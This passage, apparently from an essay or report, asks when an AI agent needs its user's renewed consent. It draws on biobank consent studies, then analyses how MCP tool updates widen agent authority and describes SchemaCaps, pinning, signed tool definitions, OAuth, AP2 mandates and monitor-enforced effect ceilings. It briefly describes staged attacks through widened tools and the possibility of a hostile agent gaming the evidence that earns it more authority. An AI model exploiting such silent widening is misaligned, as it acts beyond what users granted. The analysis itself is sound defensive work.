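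Ludman and colleagues then asked 365 of those who had agreed what they thought of the request, and published the answers in *Glad You Asked* (2010). Trinidad (2011), writing in *Science* with members of the same team, reports that 90 percent found it important that Group Health had asked. An opt-out system, in which researchers presume consent unless a person objects, would have been unacceptable to 40 percent, notice after the fact to 67 percent, and sharing with neither notice nor permission to 70 percent. Telling people afterwards would therefore have satisfied almost none of those who objected to being told nothing. A line in an AI agent's release notes is also notice after the fact.

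These respondents did not object to the database, since they had all just agreed to it. Trinidad's explanation is that they took the request as a sign of respect. The survey is limited, though, because it left out the people who declined, and its participants were older, mostly white and relatively well educated. A third of them would also have accepted notice alone.

Group Health had stayed in touch with its participants. Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, tried the same request on people from three finished lung cancer studies in Detroit, some of whom had heard nothing for ten years. They sent letters and consent forms, then telephoned those who did not reply. After setting aside people who had died or had refused further contact, they had 1,833 to find:

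- 42.3 percent consented in writing.
- 37.0 percent could not be located.
- 13.7 percent said on the telephone that they would return the form but never did.
- 5.3 percent refused.
- 1.6 percent were too ill to respond.

The work cost about $47.60 per person. In a sample of call logs, each consent took 8.6 calls on average, and in nearly half of the logs that recorded a conversation, the participant had forgotten being in the original study.

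Among those who gave a clear answer, 11 percent refused, almost the same share as in Seattle. Another 930 people could not be located or never returned the form. If they felt like the others, about a hundred of them would have refused. Counting silence as consent would enrol those hundred against their wishes, while counting it as refusal would exclude about eight hundred people who didn't mind. Cote and colleagues suspect that some who promised to return the form were politely refusing, in which case counting silence as consent would enrol even more people against their wishes.

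Other exercises also found high rates of agreement. Wallace and colleagues report that 93 percent of 1,409 participants in MONICA, a heart disease project, agreed to academic genetic research on their stored blood, and 91 percent agreed to commercial research. The Norwegian health study HUNT 2 contacted 61,426 people about adding genetic research, and only 1,185 withdrew. But the number of withdrawals doesn't show how many of the rest agreed and how many never opened the letter.

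Participants do not always like being asked to consent again. In a survey of cancer patients who had given tissue, 58 percent called re-consent a waste of time and money, while 51.7 percent said it would make them feel respected and involved. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some patients must have held both views.

People also care about who will use their data. In *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers*, 58 percent of respondents would let the same researcher reuse their DNA for the same disease without contacting them. This fell to 44 percent for a different disease, and to 31 percent for a different investigator studying the original disease. An assistant may therefore need a user's consent more when it starts passing her mail to another company's service than when it gains a new way to use the same mail.

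### Whether people use a dynamic consent system

Dynamic consent is meant to remove much of the trouble and cost of going back to people by letting them review their choices whenever they like, but in practice they seldom do. The CHRIS study in northern Italy has used dynamic consent since 2011, and Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, report that 22 of about 13,390 participants changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. They add that participants valued having this option and that more may use it as the study grows.

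Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CTRL*, tested an Australian consent website on people with inherited heart conditions. Only 91 people registered. The rate was 15.5 percent among those who heard about the site when they joined the study and 11.8 percent among those who got an email later. Of those who registered, 58 asked for a notice every time researchers shared their information. The team eventually sent such notices to 50 of them, and none logged back in. The team sees no sign in this of consent fatigue, a decline in attention as requests pile up. But people may have stayed away either because they were content or because they had deleted the email unread.

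A much larger trial shows how far the answers depend on where the question appears. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied 18,212 people in a national genetic screening project. Participants could give broad consent to future research and then, if they wished, open a page with ten detailed questions. Only 23.5 percent answered any of them. Most of the others never opened the page. Yet when a different version of the website put the same page directly in people's path, 75 of 86 answered, and when staff sat with them, all 132 did. (Both groups were small, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random.)

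The people who answered had definite views, with about 78 percent allowing universities to use their data, 59 percent allowing governments and 34 percent allowing companies. Those who never opened the page may well have had similar views, so the share of users who leave a settings page alone is a poor measure of how many are happy with the defaults.

Some participants returned to their choices when something prompted them. In total, 282 people changed their choices, mostly within an hour of first making them, but 42 made changes in the week after receiving their test results, and 43 after an email warned that their choices would soon become final. For an AI agent, this favours asking users when a real change occurs over relying on them to check their settings.

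### Consenting to a process

Defenders of broad consent say that a person can authorize a process with safeguards instead of each act. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* argues that a stored blood sample can't hurt the donor physically, so the main danger is that private information gets out. That risk depends mostly on how well the biobank is run, and hardly at all on whether a study concerns diabetes or asthma. The biobank can describe its safeguards when the donor consents, so she can know what she is risking without knowing which studies will follow.

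Opponents reply that she still doesn't know what she is agreeing to. An interviewee in *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples*, a study in Ghana and Kenya, asked, "How can that be consenting to something that I don't know."

In this general form, the objection is too broad, because it would also rule out lending someone a camera. A better objection is that donors care about more than risk. Members of the Havasupai tribe sued over research on their blood, and Trinidad quotes one who was not against science but objected that the researchers "never asked our permission". The Australian answers also support this objection, since many people who trusted universities with their data would not let companies have it. A donor who cares what her sample is used for needs to know more than what the safeguards are.

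The process can change too. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* notes that a broad consent may last up to 30 years, during which laws and research practices can change radically. A donor who authorized one set of safeguards may not have authorized the ones that replace them.

Defenders of broad consent still have a good argument when people are happy to leave the choice to others. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* reports the argument that forbidding a form of consent some people accept is paternalistic, because nobody has to take part in research. In a US survey that Trinidad cites, 48 percent preferred to consent once and 42 percent wanted a say in each use. Broad consent seems valid for the first group if researchers describe the kinds of use honestly and let people leave, but that doesn't justify assuming everyone belongs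 to that group.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Consumer AI agents mostly lack the safeguards that make broad consent defensible. *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems* gives two conditions for accepting such consent: an ethics committee or similar body must approve every new study, and participants must be able to withdraw at any time. Review boards are not perfectly independent, since many universities run their own, but a scientist who wants to use a sample does not decide whether the consent covers that use. The company behind Ana's assistant designs the update, decides whether her permission covers it and writes any notice about it. An employer's IT department can do some of a review board's work for staff accounts, but nobody does this for Ana.

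Research on stored samples does nothing further to the donor, which is why the argument from risk works there, but an agent acts in the user's name, and an email sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. In this respect, a new sending tool is more like a new medical procedure than a new study of stored blood, and the Common Rule does not allow broad consent for new procedures. The comparison with stored samples fits better when the agent only reads or sorts, though the user still has to trust the company with what the agent reads.

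Research also has a purpose that at least loosely limits it. "Helping you get things done" hardly limits an agent at all, so the limits have to come from the user's own purpose.

Other differences favour the company. A blood donor rarely gains anything from the next study, whereas Ana might be delighted to have a better assistant, and a rule that froze her tools until she approved each improvement would deprive her of some benefit every week. She can also withdraw more completely than a donor whose sample has already been used up, although she can't take back what the agent has already sent.

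Asking again is also much cheaper for the company than it was for researchers in Detroit, who had to trace people through credit records and telephone them on Saturdays. The company can ask Ana in the app, which she opens most mornings. The expense of finding people is one of the main practical arguments for broad consent in research, and it mostly doesn't apply here. Requests would still take up Ana's attention, which is a reason to ask about fewer changes but not to stop asking altogether.

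### What an advance grant would have to state

Some users may want to agree in advance to everything, and a competent adult can knowingly take a risk, but she needs a rough idea of what she could lose. Someone who gives blanket consent to future uses of her blood sample has some idea, because the sample has already been taken and later uses involve doing nothing more to her body. A user who accepts "any features we add later" might be letting the agent borrow money in her name, and a ticked box on a setup screen is very weak evidence that she meant to accept that.

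A narrower grant could be valid. Ana's might read as follows:

> Until 30 June, the company may add tools that search, sort, summarize or draft within my mailbox. It will not tell me about each one, and I might have refused some of them. No tool may send, delete or share anything, or pass my mail to another company, unless I agree to that change first. If I do not answer, I have not agreed. I can end this permission at any time and keep the tools I have already accepted.

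The first two sentences adapt two Common Rule requirements, which are to describe the kinds of use and to admit that she might dislike some of them. The rule allows an indefinite period. The end date goes further because so many of the Detroit participants had forgotten their study altogether, and a user who has forgotten a permission can't withdraw it.

The third sentence describes the changes that need a new decision by their effects, because Ana can't be expected to recognize the names of future tools. Whether software can enforce such a list as a fixed limit is a separate, technical question. Treating silence as refusal would permanently exclude willing people from research, but here it only means that Ana goes without a new feature until she next opens the app. The last sentence lets her refuse sending without losing the drafts.

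Like a power of attorney, permission given to an AI agent covers kinds of action, so someone still has to decide whether a new tool falls under one of them. Suppose a user has allowed an agent to sort her email but not to send any, and the company that provides the agent adds a tool that unsubscribes her from newsletters. The company would probably call this sorting, but unsubscribing from many newsletters requires sending an email from her address, which she has forbidden. She might well welcome the tool, and the company can find out by asking her.

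## When a tool update gives an agent more authority

Before anyone can ask Ana about an update, the client (her assistant's software) has to detect that the update gives the agent a new power. It can compare the server's current list of tools with the one Ana approved, but it needs a rule for which differences matter, since servers often publish new versions every few days and many of the edits are harmless. Programmers' standard test for an update is whether old calls still work. This test was designed to keep programs from breaking, so it does little to keep the agent within the authority Ana granted.

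### Compatible updates can add authority

An update is backward compatible if every call that was valid before is still valid afterwards, so programmers can install it without rewriting their code. Because compatibility concerns only the old calls, a backward-compatible update can still add new calls that give an agent more authority.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows the difference with Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands and work with files on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool took two arguments, the command and a time limit, and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added a "shell" argument, which accepts any text. A shell is a program, such as bash or PowerShell, that interprets typed commands. Old calls still work because the new argument is optional.

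Suppose a user had allowed the agent to run only a short list of commands she considered harmless. She would have judged them by what they do in her computer's usual shell, but the same command can do something different in another interpreter. After the update, the agent chooses the interpreter, so her unchanged list no longer limits it to the actions she approved.

The update shows no sign of bad faith. Desktop Commander's release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present the choice of shell as a convenience for people who switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt. The same release blocked some dangerous commands by default and let users restrict the agent to certain folders. But users may not have read any of this. According to Desktop Commander's *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.37*, people who installed the server by the common npx method "don't need to do anything", because it updates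 automatically.

Compatibility and authority can come apart in both directions, as these possible updates to a drafting tool show:

| Update | Do old calls still work? | Can the agent do more? |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the tool's description | Yes | No |
| Add an optional recipient address | Yes | Yes |
| Require a subject line that used to be optional | No | No |
| Add a compulsory recipient address | No | Yes |

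### The SchemaCaps definition

Ameur and colleagues call an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool acts for or how something runs. The shell argument meets this definition, as would a web address that receives results, but search filters and page numbers do not.

Write C for the set of calls that a schema accepts, and A for the set of combinations of values that its authority-bearing arguments can take in those calls. The symbol ⊆ means "lies within". Then:

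> An update is compatible if C(old) ⊆ C(new).
>
> An update is non-amplifying if A(new) ⊆ A(old).

A compatible update must accept everything the old version did, while a non-amplifying update must not accept any new values for the arguments that carry authority, though it may accept fewer. In Desktop Commander's old schema, "shell" could only be absent. The new schema allows it to be absent or to contain any text, so the update is both compatible and amplifying.

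The definition compares combinations of argument values because arguments can depend on each other. Suppose a schema requires the agent to name a file by either its number or its full path, and an update drops that requirement. The agent could already omit either argument if it supplied the other, so neither argument has gained a possible value. But the agent can now omit both in the same call, and the server then picks the file.

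Leaving out an argument can still affect what a call does. If the schema declares a default, SchemaCaps treats an omitted argument as having that value. If it doesn't, the argument gets a special value meaning that the server decides. An update that changes a default can therefore be amplifying even if the set of valid calls stays the same.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) documents how a changed default can alter what the same request does. GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates a code repository, with an optional field for making it private. When an agent gives only the repository's name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. The upgrade made users safer, but if an operator rolled it back, the same request would create a public repository. SchemaCaps can catch such a change only if the schema declares the default,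 because the client can't see a default set in the server's code or configuration.

### Deciding when to ask again

Under SchemaCaps, the client keeps a record of each approved tool, with the server's identity, a digital fingerprint of the approved schema and any conditions the user has set on the arguments. When the server publishes a new definition, the client works through these checks:

1. If the server's launch command or reported name has changed, suspend the tool and ask the user.
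2. If the client's own list of labels now marks one of the tool's arguments as harmless when it did not before, suspend and ask.
3. If the server has changed its hints about the tool in a riskier direction, for example by no longer calling it read-only, suspend and ask.
4. If the schema is identical, keep the grant, even if the description is new.
5. If the old schema links arguments to each other, as in "a number or a path", suspend and ask, because the next two checks take one argument at a time.
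6. For each argument not labelled harmless, suspend and ask if it is new to a schema that rejected extra fields, has become optional, newly accepts an explicit "null", or has a different default. Do the same if the schema starts accepting undeclared fields, or drops an argument that was compulsory or had a default.
7. Suspend and ask if an argument accepts any other value that it did not accept before, or if the software can't tell.
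8. Otherwise carry the grant over to the new schema and log the decision.

A suspended tool is hidden from the agent until the user approves the new version, restricts the values the agent may use, or refuses. The client never takes labels from the server, so a server's author gains nothing by giving a dangerous field a harmless-sounding name. Any argument without a label counts as authority-bearing. By default no arguments are labeled, so they all count as authority-bearing.

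Ameur and colleagues used the proof checker Coq to prove that a series of updates that each pass the comparison can't add up to more authority than the user first granted. Without this guarantee, a server could widen a tool's authority through many small releases, none of which looked important.

The proof assumes that the software makes each comparison correctly, which it did not always do. Ameur and colleagues generated 600 artificial schema changes for which they could compute the right answer, and 330 of them added authority. The version of the rule they submitted for peer review missed 27 of those 330, 24 of them because a required or defaulted argument had been removed. The corrected version missed none, but it also flagged 123 of the 270 changes that added no authority.

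### Ana's drafting tool under the rule

Ana's old drafting tool took a thread and the text of a reply. If its schema rejected all other fields, calls could not include a recipient's address before the update but can include any address after it. The client would then suspend the tool at the sixth check and prompt her. Under the compatibility test, it would not have prompted her, because a call without an address still works.

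Until Ana answers, the agent can't draft or send for her. She can get drafting back by accepting the new version on condition that the address stays empty, and the client then blocks any call that fills it in. Few users would think in terms of argument values, so the client would have to offer this choice as something like "Keep drafts, block sending". Ana could then refuse the new power and keep the tools she had already accepted, as she asked in the last sentence of her advance grant.

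The client won't ask Ana about the new field if the tool's old schema already accepted undeclared fields, a detail she would never see. JSON Schema, the format MCP uses, accepts them unless a programmer rules them out. If the programmer of Ana's tool didn't, the old schema would already have accepted an address, and the server would have ignored it. When the company then declared the field and began to act on it, the set of permitted values would not grow, so the client would carry over her grant without asking her. The rule does trigger a question when a schema starts accepting undeclared fields, so a server can't avoid the question by making that change in one release and adding the field in the next. But the rule doesn't help a user whose tool accepted undeclared fields from the start. A stricter client could reject them from the day the user first approves the tool.

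### How often updates widen a tool

To find out whether such updates occur in practice, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The sample included the official reference servers and a group of heavily downloaded third-party servers. They compared each release with the next and found 1,197 cases in which an existing tool's input schema had changed. Of these changes, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those widened the schema in some way.

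Most of the 412 changes may not matter much, because the count includes any new freedom on any argument. The more serious changes add or widen an authority-bearing argument. Software that predicts an argument's role from its name flagged 84 of these. Two authors labelled the arguments by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 and added 10 that the software had missed, for a total of at least 76, or about 13 percent of the compatible changes.

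All 84 changes that the software flagged came from six third-party servers and none from official ones. Two servers accounted for 62 of them. One, for automating mobile devices, had added two file-path arguments to 37 tools, and the other, for tracking software errors, had added a region address to 15. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated the share of flagged changes on random resamples of the servers, it ranged from 3.5 to 25.2 percent. The pilot shows that popular servers do widen tools in this way, but a user can't infer from it how likely her own servers are to do so.

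*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a much larger survey, covering all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. It compares the versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 40.6 percent of these had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. Most of the changed servers had rewritten their description, which need not give an agent any new power. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2 percent) had moved their network address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Because the registry doesn't record tool definitions, nobody can use it to find out when a tool gained an argument.

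Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. A user who carefully reviews a server when she installs it may be reviewing a version its developer has already replaced.

### The number of questions each rule would produce

The simplest alternative to SchemaCaps is tool pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of the approved definition and asks again whenever the fingerprint changes. Pinning can cover the whole definition or the input schema alone. Ameur and colleagues counted how many questions each rule would have produced about existing tools in the pilot:

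| When the client asks again | Questions | Compatible widenings missed, out of 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Under SchemaCaps, without labels | 645 | 0 |
| When old calls may stop working | 617 | 412 |

Pinning the whole definition is burdensome because 807 of the questions it produces concern only a new description or title. Pinning the schema avoids those questions but still produces one when a tool becomes more restricted.

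The last two totals are close, but they consist mostly of different questions. Under the compatibility rule, the client asks users about the 617 changes that broke old calls or might have. Under SchemaCaps, it lets 394 of these through because they gave the agent nothing new, but asks about 421 of the 580 compatible changes, including all 412 that widened something. Only about 220 questions are therefore the same under both rules. SchemaCaps mostly warns users that the agent may be able to do more, rather than that something may break.

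A client could also keep the grant if the old schema already accepted every call that the new one accepts. That rule would have produced 693 questions and still missed seven amplifying changes, because it doesn't check what happens when an argument is left out. Using the software that guesses from names which arguments carry authority would have cut the questions to 413. But a quarter of the arguments it flagged were harmless, and it missed at least 40 percent of those that carried authority.

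These totals exclude the 907 tools that servers added during the period, which need approval under every rule. Anthropic's real Gmail update belongs in this group because it added sending as separate tools. Ameur and colleagues did not measure how many of the 645 questions users would have found pointless, and they warn that so many questions may lead users to approve automatically.

They also staged attacks on widened tools and recorded which rules stopped them. All the attacks succeeded under the compatibility rule, while pinning and SchemaCaps without labels stopped every one that relied on a visible change to the schema. With labels guessed from names, SchemaCaps let one through. When they replayed six real widenings, including Desktop Commander's, the compatibility rule accepted all six, while pinning and SchemaCaps suspended them. The staged attacks used a scripted agent that always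 attempted the harmful action, so they don't measure how often a real model would attempt it.

### What current products do

On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to see what each does when an approved tool's schema widens. They ran four, read the source code of one and relied on documentation for three. For the live tests, they built a server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session. The change lifted a restriction on which files the tool could read and added a web address to send results to, but kept the tool's name and description the same.

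They found no product that asks the user to approve a widened tool again:

- The official MCP developer kits for TypeScript and Python passed the widened call through. A developer who wants a check has to write it.
- Vercel's AI developer kit did the same by default. It has an optional function that reports any change to a tool, but in code comments that Socket reproduces, Vercel leaves it to the app's developer to store the original fingerprint and decide how to respond.
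- VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, identifies a tool by its name, so an approval survives the change. Claude Code's documentation describes permission rules that also match tool names.
- The security scanner mcp-scan fingerprinted only the description, and its developers later removed even that.
- Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor could not be determined, because both are closed products and their documentation doesn't cover such changes.

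As of early December 2026, neither VS Code nor Vercel appears to have announced a change, and the MCP standard doesn't require one. The changes listed for the specification's July revision include neither tool versioning nor a rule on renewed approval (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a proposal to make servers publish a fingerprint of every tool was still open in May, and it isn't among the July changes. The revision did allow schemas to use any keyword in the JSON Schema standard, including those that link arguments to each other. If developers use these linking keywords more, SchemaCaps will ask more often, because it asks whenever the old schema contains such links.

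By contrast, ChatGPT, which the survey left out, keeps a "frozen" snapshot of an approved app's tools until a workspace administrator refreshes and republishes it, according to a forum reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification*. For apps in OpenAI's public directory, a developer who changes a description, a schema or the list of tools must submit a new version for review, according to a reply to jbrodriguez in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. A widened schema therefore doesn't reach the agent unnoticed. OpenAI's review is the closest thing consumers have to a medical review board, at least for tools from other companies. But users see no prompt to approve the update, and a reviewer's approval doesn't settle whether a particular user agreed to the app's new power.

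A tool update can require a new decision from users, but only if the new action needs a permission from the account provider that they have not already given. When OpenAI added actions that write data to its Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps, it told users in *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* that some existing connections might need reconnecting, and it asked administrators to review the permissions. Claude's Gmail connector, by contrast, had Google's permission to send from the start, so adding a send feature would not require a new permission.

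### Signed versions and browser extensions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) came before SchemaCaps and is stricter. It proposes that the provider cryptographically sign each tool definition and that the client check the signature for forgery or alteration. Any change to the tool's function, description, schema or permissions requires a new version number, and the user has to approve each new version. If the content changes but the version number doesn't, the client treats this as tampering and also asks the user for approval.

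Unlike SchemaCaps, ETDI prompts the user when a provider changes what a tool does without changing its schema, as long as the provider honestly issues a new version. But correcting a typo triggers the same request as an update that adds a free choice of shell. Pinning the whole definition works similarly, and it produced 2,004 questions, which gives some idea of the burden. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to design these requests carefully to keep the system usable.

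Web browsers have used a narrower rule for years. According to Chrome's *Permission warning guidelines*, when a developer adds a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Other updates install silently. Oliver Dunk of the Chrome extensions team explains, in a reply to Lobanov's *Extension new permissions* (2025), that users see no prompt if they have already consented to something wider. The SchemaCaps condition applies the same idea to the values of arguments instead of a fixed list of permissions.

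Developers can lose users by asking for new permissions. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock reports losing the 50,000 within days of adding a permission covering cookie, camera and microphone settings. On an average day, about 700 people uninstalled the extension. Some of the 50,000 must have decided against the permission, and others may never have dealt with the prompt.

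Losses on this scale give developers a reason to request every permission they might want in the first version, when users expect to be asked. A server's author could avoid SchemaCaps questions in the same way, by accepting undeclared fields and defining arguments as broadly as possible from the start. Comparing versions protects users only if the first version was reasonably narrow.

Chrome and SchemaCaps also treat dropped permissions differently. If an extension drops a permission, the user's original grant still includes it, according to Chromium's documentation, so the developer could presumably restore it later without a new prompt. Under SchemaCaps, a grant that has carried over to a narrower schema stays narrow, and the client prompts the user if the tool widens again. Chrome's approach spares the user a prompt, but SchemaCaps suits AI agents better because the user may since have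 exempted the narrower tool from approval or forgotten that it ever did more.

### A different tool behind the same schema

The main gap in these comparisons is that a tool's behaviour can change while its schema stays the same. In the staged tests, no rule detected such a change, including pinning. The company could update Ana's drafting tool so that leaving out the address means "send to whoever wrote last". The schema and every call the agent makes would stay the same. A new model, a longer memory or a new phase of the task doesn't show up in a schema either.

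Kim and Kang found real releases with this property. Two versions of a reference server for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, describe the relevant tool identically, but given the same input, the older version creates a file and the newer one rejects it. One version of DBHub, a database server, altered data even in read-only mode. A later version prevents this, again with no visible change to the schema. Both updates were repairs that made users safer, but they show that tools with identical schemas can have different effects. A user whose provider went back to the older version would get no warning.

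ETDI narrows the gap slightly by letting a provider include a fingerprint of the tool's backend interface. But the fingerprint covers only the interface that the provider declares, and the code behind it can change. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading the user's financial documents without changing its version number. If the declared interface also stayed the same, the fingerprint would still match. ChatGPT's snapshots have a similar limit, because they preserve a tool's description while its code runs on the developer's own server. The advice in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* is to update the live server when a description changes and then submit the new version. Meanwhile, ChatGPT keeps using the old description.

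Kim and Kang propose a system that reads a server's official source code to work out what a particular call would do under the new release. In a test on six calls that were waiting to run when the server changed, it completed the three whose results stayed private and blocked the three whose results would have become public, whereas strict pinning stopped all six. Experts first have to write and review a profile of each server's code, and the system covers only the kinds of effect that the profile describes. Four profiles were enough for 32 official releases, though three of those releases needed further human review.

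This approach depends on access to the source code. If the company behind Ana's assistant runs the drafting tool on its own computers and keeps the code private, nobody outside the company can check what the tool now does when the address is omitted. Her remaining protection would be a limit enforced by someone else, such as a Google token that allows drafting but not sending, but none of Google's main Gmail permissions sets that limit.

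## Grants with fixed limits and conditions for asking again

Ana needs a limit that holds even if the company changes what a tool does without changing its description. The limit would have to cover the effects the agent can have, whatever tools it uses, and something outside the agent would have to enforce it. She also needs to settle which changes require the company to ask her again. Current permission systems set rough limits, but they mostly don't deal with later changes.

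### What permission to send mail leaves open

The permissions Ana approves on Google's sign-in page, such as reading or sending mail, are OAuth scopes. Kadaboina (2026) calls them "discrete, static, and binary" in *Anumati* because they can only permit or refuse a request, not attach conditions to it.

Suppose Ana decides she does want the assistant to send some replies, and she approves the OAuth scope for sending. She is thinking of short answers to people who have written to her, such as confirming a dentist appointment. But the same scope lets the agent write to strangers, accept a job offer in her name or attach a letter from her doctor. Google can't reject these messages for lack of permission, because the scope doesn't restrict recipients, contents or purposes.

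Google's access tokens usually expire after about an hour, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. But expiry does little to limit Ana's grant, which can continue for months, because the assistant normally also holds a refresh token that it can exchange for a new access token without involving her.

Incremental authorization is more useful. The assistant asks for each OAuth scope only when it first needs it, so Ana might approve access to her mail today and to her calendar later, when she first asks about a meeting. MCP added this in November 2025, according to Kadaboina. Incremental authorization doesn't help when a scope she has already approved covers the new function, as with sending email in Claude's Gmail connector.

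RFC 9396, an internet standard from 2023, lets an app make a much more specific request by sending a structured description of what it wants to do instead of naming an OAuth scope. One example in the standard is a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. The bank can show the customer these details and issue a token for that payment alone. A mail provider could similarly offer permission to send one reply, in one thread, to one address, but the standard leaves each service to define which details it accepts. The standard suits actions that the user can describe beforehand, but Ana can't describe replies to mail she hasn't received.

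*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) extends OAuth so that a service can tell who is acting and for whom. The user issues a delegation token that links her identity to a particular agent and states the limits on what the agent may do. The token makes it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards, but it doesn't make a vague limit more precise.

Even precise permissions can add up to something the user never approved. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that software should decide whether an action is authorized at each tool call, not through one broad approval at the start. They list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems. Ana may be happy for the agent to read her doctor's letters and to answer her sister,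 but not to use what it learned from the letters in its answers.

### Purchases within signed limits

Developers have gone furthest with fixed limits in payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. An open mandate states constraints on a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate authorizes one particular purchase. Suppose a user wants a train ticket for under 80 euros and doesn't want to wait while the agent looks for one. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works as follows:

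1. The agent drafts open mandates that contain the user's constraints.
2. She reviews and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software without a language model.
3. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
4. When the agent finds a ticket, the merchant signs the details of the sale, and the agent signs closed mandates for that sale.
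5. The merchant checks the sale against the user's constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment.

Even if the agent gets a new model or new tools, the merchant and the payment company still enforce the limits the user approved. They do this with ordinary code, which a persuasive message can't influence. The agent also can't present a second open mandate until a merchant or payment company has rejected the first, which stops it from using one approval for several purchases.

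The method is weakest at the first step, because AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent writes 800 euros instead of 80, the user has to notice the mistake. The method also depends on a second party that will check. A merchant has good reason to confirm that a customer authorized a sale, but someone who receives an email from Ana's address has no way to ask what she allowed her assistant to send.

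### Narrowing without approval and widening with it

A limit that suits the start of a task may not suit the rest of it. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that lets an agent's limits change as it works. A policy lists the tool calls the agent may make, and the software compares each proposed policy with the current one. The new policy takes effect automatically unless it allows something extra, such as tools that read email and send Slack messages, in which case someone has to approve it first. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink without explicit approval, a guarantee the paper calls "monotonic confinement."

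SchemaCaps treats a tool's arguments in much the same way. The rule makes sense because a narrower policy can't expose the user to anything new, though it can stop the agent from finishing its task.

It leaves two gaps, however. If Ana's policy permits every call to the drafting tool, and the company then gives that tool the power to send, the policy hasn't changed, so there is nothing for her to approve. Each approval also becomes the starting point for the next request, so a user who agrees to ten small expansions may end up granting far more power than she would have accepted on the first day.

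### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

Zhang and Zhang close both gaps by separating the question of whether an old grant is still valid from the question of how much the agent may do under it. Most systems combine the two. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also distinguishes between whether a grant remains valid and how its effects are contained.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a grant fixes three things when the user makes it:

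- The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the grant. An effect combines a type of action with the thing it acts on, such as saving a draft in Ana's mailbox. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.
- The starting authority, P(0), is the set of effects the agent may have at first. It lies within B.
- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant survives.

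While the agent works, its software can propose a different set of permitted effects. A monitor, which is a separate program that the agent can't alter, then applies one rule:

> P = P(proposed) ∩ B

The symbol ∩ keeps only the effects in both sets, so any effect above the ceiling is excluded. A reduction applies immediately. Any other change, including swapping one effect for another, requires the kind of evidence the grant specified in advance, such as a record of successful work.

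The monitor also tracks changes since the user made the grant. If a change falls outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if every effect the agent may have is still below the ceiling.

The evidence rule offers limited protection because the agent often produces the evidence itself. A coding agent may run the tests that earn it more authority, and an attacker who controls the agent could make it pass them. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat evidence as a way to avoid ordinary mistakes. Against a hostile agent, the user can rely only on B, unless the extra authority depends on something the agent can't supply, such as a person's signature. They object to schemes that eventually remove all limits on an agent that performs well. They also expect authority to rise gradually to the ceiling and stay there, so they suggest removing permissions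 that the agent hasn't used for some time.

### Ana's mailbox under the model

Suppose five effects matter in Ana's mailbox: reading, drafting, sorting, sending and deleting. She sets

> B = {read, draft, sort}
>
> P(0) = {read, draft}

and her envelope covers all updates to existing tools. Two months later, the company's update gives the drafting tool the power to send, and the software proposes to let the agent use it:

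> P = {read, draft, send} ∩ {read, draft, sort} = {read, draft}

The grant doesn't allow the agent to send email, but the agent can still write drafts for Ana, and nobody has to ask for her consent again. If she later wants it to send replies, she can make a new grant with a higher limit, perhaps only for replies to people already in the thread.

If the company adds sorting instead, the proposed set lies entirely within B. The agent can start sorting once it meets the evidence condition, which might be a month without a complaint from Ana. She doesn't need to decide again, because she accepted sorting on the first day.

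Her envelope could have been stricter, like the advance grant imagined earlier, which accepted only new tools that search, sort, summarize or draft. An update that adds sending would fall outside that list, so the monitor would suspend the whole grant and she would lose her drafts until she answered. This seems worse for her than the broad envelope, because the ceiling already blocks sending. A user with a low ceiling can reasonably let her grant survive many kinds of change, but one who has given an agent access to her bank account should probably accept very few.

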